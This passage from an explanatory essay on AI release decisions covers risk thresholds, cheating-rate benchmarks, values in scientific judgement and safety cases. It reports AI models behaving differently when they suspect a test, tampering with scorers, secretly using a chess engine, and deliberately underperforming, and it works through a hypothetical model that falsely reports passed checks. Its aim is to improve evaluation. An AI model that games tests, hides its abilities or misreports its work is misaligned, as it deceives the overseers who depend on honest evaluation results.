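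Evaluation awareness can invalidate the limit. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and covered one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. But if K behaves like Fable 5.2 and suspected a test in many of its 300 runs, more runs of the same kind would give a tighter limit on the rate in tests, which could be lower than the rate in deployment.

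Readers also need to know what a developer counted to get a published result of zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines a few such results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither number can be used directly in the formula as a count of independent runs. A reported "0%" may also be a small nonzero rate that was rounded down.

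### Reporting a result for every threshold

A published evaluation has many readers, and its publisher can't know all their thresholds. Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests, because patients differ in how much they fear a missed disease or an unnecessary operation. Decision curve analysis, which dates from 2006, deals with it by calculating how useful a test would be at each threshold in a plausible range. The measure is called net benefit:

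net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold. For AI models, a true positive is a dangerous model that the reviewer withholds, and a false positive is a safe one. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, and it converts wrongly withheld models into the same unit as dangerous ones stopped. For Ruth each wrongly withheld model counts as 1/99 of a dangerous one stopped, and for Omar as 1/9.

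Suppose researchers build 100 test models and secretly train ten of them to commit sabotage. Another team, without knowing which ones, runs an alignment evaluation that flags eight of the ten and 18 of the other 90. For Omar, following the evaluation is worth as much as stopping 6 dangerous models with no false alarms (8 − 18/9 = 6). The table compares this with withholding or releasing all 100 models.

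| Threshold | Withhold all 100 | Withhold the 26 flagged | Release all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ruth) | **9.1** | 7.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.3 | **7.1** | 0 |
| 10% (Omar) | 0 | **6.0** | 0 |
| 50% | −80 | −10 | **0** |

Omar should follow the evaluation, but Ruth does better by withholding every model. Two of the 74 unflagged models (2.7%) are saboteurs, which is too high a share for Ruth. Among the 26 flagged models the share is 31%, so someone with a threshold of 50% would release even those. The evaluation is useful to anyone whose threshold is between 2.7% and 31%, and a report could state that range without endorsing any threshold within it.

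The useful range depends on how common dangerous models are, which the researchers set at 10%. A reader who thinks only 1% of real models are dangerous can redo the calculation using the evaluation's error rates. The evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so the range becomes about 0.25% to 3.9%. Ruth should now follow the evaluation, while Omar should release everything. The developer therefore needs to publish the error rates so that readers can apply their own priors and thresholds.

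Medical examples show what a reasonable range of thresholds looks like. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts serious prostate cancer in men with a suspicious blood test. Using the model is better than giving everyone a biopsy, except for patients so worried about cancer that their threshold is below 2% or 3%. They stop the curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% to show how much the result depends on preferences, but draws conclusions only from the 5% to 30% range, which was chosen in advance.

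Decision curves are hard to apply to AI models because they need cases with known answers. The breast cancer study had 569 samples, but nobody has hundreds of finished AI models that are known to be safe or dangerous, and models trained to misbehave are only a rough substitute. The method is more practical for smaller decisions, such as whether to stop an agent's run, because testers can plant sabotage in some runs and know which ones.

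### Three cutoffs applied to real models

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. One part measures, for 20 models, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. The table applies three possible cutoffs to nine of the models.

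| Model | Cheating rate | Cutoff 1% | Cutoff 5% | Cutoff 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | pass | pass | pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | fail | pass | pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | fail | pass | pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | fail | pass | pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | fail | fail | pass |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | fail | fail | fail |
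| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | fail | fail | fail |

On the same data, one model passes at a 1% cutoff, four at 5% and five at 10%. These cutoffs apply to how often an agent cheated in a test, whereas Ruth's and Omar's thresholds apply to the probability that a model is dangerous. To get from a cheating rate to a probability of danger, a reviewer has to judge how cheating in these scenarios relates to danger in use.

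Some of the passes are also uncertain. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a reviewer who wanted the upper end to be below 5% would fail it. Averaging over 25 scenarios also hides whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. The difference matters a great deal to a company whose work resembles the one bad scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so the company can check.

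A different benchmark can reverse the verdict. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, so both would fail the 5% cutoff that they pass here. The verdict also depends on what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess, and Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined its "own ability" as its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. A grader could reasonably count the first 20 attempts as cheating, which gives a rate of 100%, or as a misunderstanding, which gives a rate of zero.

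A verdict also depends on how well the grader detects cheating, since a poor grader could let a model pass a strict cutoff. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the logs from a hacking benchmark. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. NIST presents its figures as what its tool detected, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

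### Where the method fails

The rule needs a value for *p*, and often nobody has a good one. Other industries use numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this use. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also warned that companies may produce artificially low estimates to meet a numerical limit.

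A rough range for *p* can still be enough to reach a verdict. If Ruth and Omar agree only that the probability is between 2% and 8%, Ruth should withhold K and Omar should release it, and a more precise estimate within that range would change neither verdict. If the range is 2% to 30%, Ruth should still withhold K, but Omar's verdict should be recorded as "undecided", with a note that it depends on whether the probability is above 10%.

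The formula can also give the wrong threshold when reviewers define danger carelessly. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that it assumes the probability and the losses are independent. Suppose a reviewer defines a dangerous model as one that will contribute to a successful attack, and then reduces *L* because most attempted attacks fail. This counts the chance of failure twice and makes the threshold too high.

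If a reviewer thinks a dangerous release would be a million times as bad as withholding a safe model, the threshold is about one in a million. No realistic set of tests could show a probability that low, so the reviewer would withhold every model whatever the tests found. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 independent clean trials could not halve the odds of an unacceptable rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. With an infinite loss, any probability above zero would be too high, and it is hard to justify a probability of exactly zero. If withholding a model also carried some chance of an infinite loss, perhaps because a more reckless developer would take the lead, the rule would give no answer. Koessler and colleagues describe other standards that regulators use, such as making a risk as low as is reasonably practicable. These don't require anyone to multiply a tiny probability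 by an enormous loss, though someone still has to decide what is practicable.

A rate of misbehaviour doesn't measure how much harm each case does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about serious incidents, so the true mix could be milder. Still, differences in severity can change how two models compare. If one model cheats in 8% of runs and 3.4% of its cheats are severe, it does severe damage in about 0.27% of runs. If another cheats in 0.8% of runs and half of its cheats are severe, it does severe damage in 0.4% of runs. A 5% cutoff on cheating would fail the first model and pass the second, even though the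 second does severe damage more often.

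## Whether evidence can be stated without value judgements

Reviewers with different thresholds can use the same evaluation record only if they accept its definition of a failure. Someone has to choose that definition, and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can make such choices without also judging how bad a mistake would be.

A measured deception rate can depend on how the grader treats ambiguous cases. In 300 runs, testers ask K, the invented model, to repair a program and report on its work. In 4 runs, K writes in its reasoning that it will hide a failed check, then reports that every check passed. In 14 others, K makes the same false report, but the check failed many steps earlier, and the transcript doesn't show whether K was lying or had lost track. A grader who counts only the clear cases gets a deception rate of 1.3%, while one who also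 counts the ambiguous cases gets 6%.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula for withholding a model follows the same reasoning, but Rudner applied it to the science itself. A researcher who picks a 5% significance level, for example, is choosing how often to accept a false alarm when there is no real effect.

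On this view, a grader who marks an ambiguous transcript as deception accepts the hypothesis that K lied. If K didn't lie, the record makes it look worse than it is, and people may lose a useful model. If the grader marks the transcript as honest and K did lie, the record omits a warning. The grader has to weigh these errors to choose between 1.3% and 6%.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet to vaccinate pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor to vaccinate children, and the hypothesis that the vaccine is free of active virus doesn't specify who will receive it. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would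 be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey's solution was for the scientist to give the doctor and the vet the same probability that the vaccine is free of active virus, and let each of them decide whether to use it.

K's grader could do the same by giving each ambiguous transcript a probability of deception. If each probability is 30%, the expected number of deceptive runs is 4 + 14 × 0.3 = 8.2, a rate of 2.7%.

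Rudner had already answered this proposal. A scientist who settles on a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

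Jeffrey's reply is reasonable for private beliefs, since a person can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a claim about that confidence. It is less convincing for published figures, because a grader who publishes 30% has decided to stop checking whether 20% or 50% would be better, and the harm an error could do is a good reason to check for longer. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

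Reporting probabilities still makes each judgement matter less. If the grader should have written 40% instead of 30%, K's expected rate rises from 2.7% to 3.2%. Under a yes-or-no rule, the rate for the same transcripts rises from 1.3% to 6%.

### Judgements made while classifying data

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that values matter only when someone uses the result. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they matter much earlier. Douglas takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The same risk arises when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Decision-makers may never hear about these choices, so they can't apply their own values to them.

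One of Douglas's examples is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and then examined slides of the animals' livers. Pathologists reread the slides from the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The table shows Douglas's figures for how many rats had liver tumours according to each reading.

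| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the 10-nanogram dose, the count ranged from 9 to 27 rats, although nobody had repeated the experiment. The 1990 panel used a new classification system meant to make such readings clearer, but its seven experts still disagreed and decided by majority vote. The panel's lower counts led Maine to relax its regulation.

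A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who treats them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them. The same applies to K's grader with the 14 ambiguous transcripts. The grader has little reason to consider the consequences of an error on the 4 clear ones, because there is almost no chance of making one. Even when consequences matter, Douglas holds that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

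Hiding which animals received the chemical helps only in part. A strict or lenient pathologist would then treat both groups alike, and the difference between them would stay about the same. But livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, so experts could recognise them. Most of the borderline growths were also in those groups. Graders who compare K with an older model might likewise recognise K's writing style. If most of the ambiguous transcripts come from K, a lenient rule also favours K, even when the graders don't know which model wrote each transcript.

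Some of the dioxin evidence did not depend on how pathologists classified the borderline growths. All three readings showed significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the undosed rats, and no significant increase at the lowest dose. People who disagreed about individual slides could still agree on these findings, though not on the size of the increase.

### Avoiding the judgement by hedging

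Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, grants that scientists need value judgements to give plain answers under uncertainty, but denies that they must give such answers. They can instead report a range, say that something is possible, or make a conditional statement. Betz's motive is the democratic principle that legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should choose a society's goals.

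A grader could hedge by reporting that K deceived its users in 4 to 18 of 300 runs, depending on how one classifies 14 ambiguous transcripts, or that the rate is 1.3% if deception requires explicit evidence of intent. Neither statement requires the grader to decide whether K lied in the ambiguous runs or to give a probability such as 30%, which may have little basis.

Betz's main example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to one for which scientists can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. As Betz reads it, experts who can't agree on a range should try to give an order of magnitude instead.

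In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Any remaining doubt would then be irrelevant in practice.

This works for K's range only if the graders sorted the other 286 transcripts correctly. A lie mistaken for an honest report would raise the upper figure above 18. Widening the claim to "between 0 and 300 runs" would make it certain but useless. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and how far to hedge seems to be one of them. A wide range is less likely to be wrong, but it may hide a warning that readers needed.

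### Results that fit more than one theory

Reviewers who agree completely about how harmful each kind of error would be can still interpret a result differently, because they have different theories of how models work. Two deliberately unrealistic cases show why. Suppose K solves every task in a hacking test. A look-up table that stored only the answers to those tasks would get the same score but couldn't hack anything else. Now suppose K fails every task. A model that recognised the test and sent its tasks to a harmless component would also fail, while keeping its full hacking ability for everything else.

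The scores alone can't rule out that real models work like this, even if nobody believes they do. Reviewers rule it out with assumptions, often unstated, about how trained models behave on new inputs. Adding more tasks doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, since a larger table could also contain the answers to the new tasks.

Milder versions of both problems occur. Astra might have seen some of its test material in training, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about the benchmark. A record can include the assumption that connects the tests to real use, and testers can then try to check it, for example by using unfamiliar tasks or examining the model's internal workings.

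In the dioxin case, theory and values both mattered. Some scientists thought the tumours resulted from liver damage, which probably stops below a certain dose, and inferred that a low dose was safe. Others objected that a group of 50 rats was too small to reveal a 1% increase in cancer. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries such as the United States that did not. More data could help to show which theory was right, but until then regulators had to choose which error they would rather risk.

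### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, a social science experiment, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much such choices can change a result. They gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams first worked independently, then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their analyses.

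The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, nine did not, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Neither their expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the quality ratings they received from other analysts readily explained the spread. A review of statistical practice, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), also reports that expertise did not explain the variation in several studies of this kind.

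Part of the problem was that the teams interpreted the question differently. Some took it to be about the simple difference in red cards, while others tried to isolate discrimination by adjusting for things like position. Two sociologists later fixed the question as one about discrimination and ran 486 reasonable analyses of the same data. The standard deviation of their estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. But the data left out possible explanations, such as each player's exact minutes on the pitch, so all 486 analyses could be wrong in the same way.

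K's testers should therefore define deception before asking several teams to measure it, because reporting something false is different from knowingly reporting something false. Even with a clear definition, one team's analysis can't show how much the result depends on that team's choices.

Such comparisons used to take dozens of teams months or years. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes making them with AI agents, which can produce many analyses cheaply. A company could use these agents to find and publish the most flattering result, or it could publish the full range of results. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts tried alternative analyses of published papers. For 41 of the 55 affected findings, only one analyst identified the problem, so a single checker would miss many problems. Human experts then examined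 five cases from one of the AI systems. In two, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original analysis, and the other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions. People therefore still have to judge which alternatives are reasonable, or poor analyses will exaggerate the uncertainty.

### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators faced the same dispute in practice. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Risk assessment covers what harm a substance can do, at what doses, and how many people are exposed. Risk management means choosing a response, taking into account its cost and political consequences.

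The Council acknowledged in 1983 that assessors fill gaps in the science with choices that are partly policy. It asked agencies to publish written assessments that distinguished the scientific basis of their conclusions from the policy basis, and to follow consistent guidelines for filling the gaps. It did not want to move assessment into a separate institution. Critics sometimes treat the Council's approach as a division between pure science and values. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes a traditional view in which expert assessment is free of contentious value judgements, and uses dioxin to argue against that view.

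The Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) changed the order of work by recommending that officials and affected groups help define the problem at the start, and that discussion and analysis continue to inform each other. Its reason was that an accurate assessment can still be useless if it answers a question that the people affected don't care about. K's developer could similarly ask outside reviewers, before the test, whether a false report counts as deception when the model may have lost track.

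### Showing which choices change the verdict

When testers can't avoid a choice, they can often report the result for each reasonable option. Suppose a check failed in only 200 of K's 300 runs. Testers could divide the number of deceptive runs by 300, or by the 200 in which K had a failure to hide. Combined with the two grading rules, these two denominators give four rates.

| What counts as deception | Share of all 300 runs | Share of the 200 runs with a failed check |
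|---|---|---|
| 4 clear cases | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 clear and 14 ambiguous cases | 6.0% | 9.0% |

A reviewer with a 1% cutoff would fail K on all four rates, and one with a 10% cutoff would pass it on all four, so neither needs to settle the grading dispute. For a reviewer with a 5% cutoff, the verdict depends on how the ambiguous transcripts are graded, and the choice between 200 and 300 runs makes no difference. If the testers publish the 14 transcripts, that reviewer can regrade them under a different rule.

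The table still reflects its authors' judgement about which choices to vary. They can't recalculate the result for tasks they never ran, or disclose an assumption they didn't notice. *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* (Stamenkovic, 2023) argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, even though they can't exclude it. Rudner himself wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they had made and those they might have made instead. By that standard, a record with all four rates and the disputed transcripts is more objective than one that gives only 1.3% or only 6%.

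## Safety cases and where they place the verdict

A safety case is a written argument from evaluation results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Evaluation records don't contain this argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer usually writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe.

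Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe why other industries followed. A British committee observed in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. With a safety case, a company can choose its own methods but has to justify them. That suits AI, where methods change quickly and regulators have few settled rules to impose. Anthropic's risk reports closely resemble safety cases.

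### The parts of an argument

Much of the work on safety arguments draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into six parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The table applies these parts to K, the invented model that took a hacking test.

| Part | In the case of K |
|---|---|
| Claim | K cannot break into a well-defended company network |
| Data | K completed 6 of 50 practice tasks and none of the 15 hardest |
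| Warrant | A model that fails the hardest practice tasks would also fail against a well-defended network |
| Backing | Security experts compared the tasks with real break-ins |
| Qualifier | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Unless the testers' tools were poor, or K failed on purpose |

Reviewers who agree on the data may still reject the warrant. They might argue, for example, that real networks have weaknesses that the practice tasks left out. A company that publishes only its scores and conclusion, as OpenAI did with its biology tests for o3, leaves the warrant unstated.

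Safety engineers usually draw their arguments as diagrams, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes two common notations. In one of them, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a broad claim sits at the top, more specific claims support it, and evidence supports the most specific ones. The "arguments" are the steps between claims. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each way an attacker might use K. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check, so that "K is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "K fails this set of flaw-finding tasks". A side-claim attached to the step, much like Toulmin's warrant, states the assumption behind it, in this case that the tasks are representative of real flaws.

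Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six elements. Its goals, strategies and solutions correspond roughly to claims, arguments and evidence in CAE, and it has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The extra symbols make a GSN diagram more complicated, but they can show, for instance, that an argument about K applies only while K runs on its developer's own servers. Unlike formal argument graphs, neither notation has rules for calculating which claims survive an objection.

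### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objectives are what has to be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments are the reasons why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope is the set of conditions under which all of this holds.

In the illustrative sketch, the objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It also allows for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software, after which the developer has to write a new case. The argument is that the model stays below several "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and the evidence includes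 test results, expert consultations and a report from outside testers.

The tolerance for risk appears in the objective, in the figures 1 in 10 million and 1,000 deaths. The argument is about the model's abilities, so the developer still has to show that a model below the red lines would keep the risk within those limits. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about companies' safety frameworks. A developer that has kept to its own capability thresholds must also explain why models below them are safe enough.

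### From the top claim to a test result

Goemans and colleagues developed a safety case for hacking in much more detail, as a template for developers to fill in. It is an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a system couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. A developer can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the system would behave well even if it could cause harm (a trustworthiness argument).

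The template's top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues did not include a number in it because they thought nobody could reliably check one. They also assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided what risk is acceptable, taking the system's benefits into account.

Below this claim, the developer divides the risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and claims that the risk from each is acceptable. The developer must also claim that the total risk is acceptable, because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together.

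The template then separates conventional cyberattacks from new kinds that AI might make possible. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for these the developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Some harm may happen before the developer reacts. Goemans and colleagues also warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

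For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical training but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the system gives this person no "uplift", which the template defines as raising an attacker to a higher tier of skill. The next tier is a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years' professional experience. A smaller improvement doesn't count, and neither does help that lets the same analyst attack ten times as many targets. Goemans and colleagues recognise that later versions should cover the scale and frequency of attacks.

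The developer next chooses tasks to stand in for real attacks. The template has one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. In both sets, the system must retrieve a hidden string of characters. For each set, the developer picks the score at which the system would be useful to the analyst, ideally by testing how well people from each tier do on the tasks without help. The evidence at the bottom is then a plain result, such as a score below that of the apprentices on the flaw-finding tasks.

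A final group of claims concerns elicitation. Testers need to try harder if the attacker in the risk model is a state rather than an amateur, but they can stop once more effort brings diminishing returns, even under the most demanding standard. The developer also has to argue that the system didn't deliberately underperform. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this, but OpenAI's findings about Astra have since made that claim much harder to support.

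The table lists where someone has to choose a risk tolerance and what happens to the evidence if a reviewer would choose a different one.

| Place in the template | What someone has to choose | If a reviewer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | How much total risk is acceptable, given the benefits | All test results stay usable |
| Risk domains | How much of that total may come from cyberattacks | All test results stay usable |
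| New kinds of attack | How much harm may happen before the developer reacts | Monitoring records stay usable, but the emergency plan may be too slow |
| Risk models | Which attackers and targets to consider, and how much improvement counts as uplift | Scores stay usable, but a new attacker or target may need new tests |
| Tasks | Which score is high enough to cause concern | Scores stay usable |
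| Elicitation | How hard the testers must try | Testers may have to repeat the tests |

### Leaving the tolerance open

A developer who claims that K is "acceptably safe" or "poses no unacceptable risk" puts a verdict at the top of the argument. A reviewer with a stricter standard for acceptable risk has to reject that claim even if they agree with everything below it.

The developer could instead state the tolerance as a parameter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than $X billion in losses, or Y deaths, is no more than Z%. Suppose the evidence about K supports an upper limit of 0.1% a year on the probability of attacks that cost more than $1 billion. A reviewer who would accept 0.2% can approve K's release. Another who would accept only 0.01% can't approve it yet,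 but can keep the same tests and risk models and ask what further evidence or safeguards would lower the figure.

This works only if someone can estimate the probability, which Goemans and colleagues doubted. Reviewers can still adjust the tolerances at lower levels of the argument without such an estimate. If the developer publishes K's score alongside the average scores of novices, apprentices and experienced practitioners, each reviewer can decide which comparison matters. A reviewer who worries about small improvements can compare K's score with the novices' average.

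Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, also separates results from their interpretation. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes a "measured" claim about what the evidence is from a "useful" claim about what it means for the argument. For example, a report of K's score is a measured claim, while the conclusion that K cannot break into a real network is a useful claim.

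### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod aircraft

People who write a safety case usually know what conclusion they want to reach. The best-known critic of the approach is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among Leveson's criticisms: people trying to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list post that appears to be Leveson's own summary, adds that reviewers have the same bias. The post argues that rules based on past experience will work better unless someone finds a way to combat this bias.

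On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

BAE Systems, which manufactured the aircraft, wrote the Nimrod's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that careful work would have identified the fire risks from one of the aircraft's ducts and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, and would have prevented the loss.

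The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. But many of those involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flight. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that an adviser who should have provided independent assurance signed off BAE's reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them.

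The accident supports Leveson's criticism, because the people writing the case believed the verdict before they had looked properly for hazards. It is weaker evidence that safety cases themselves make systems more dangerous, since an adviser who doesn't read the reports could miss a fire risk with or without a safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases and keep using them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes the recommendation to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

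Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases, but they too consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The practitioners' opinion is limited evidence because they may have the same bias.

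### Looking for reasons to doubt

The main remedy is to search for and record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion is false, from undercutting ones, which are only reasons to doubt it. If K broke into a well-defended network during a trial, that would rebut the claim that it can't. If the testers had given K a broken tool, that would undercut the claim. K might still be a poor hacker, but its low score would no longer support that conclusion.

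Assurance 2.0 requires this search. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method, reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters, and only then consider how confident to be. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a completed case to record the defeaters its authors have answered. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after assessing the risk. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning no credible new information would change its conclusion.

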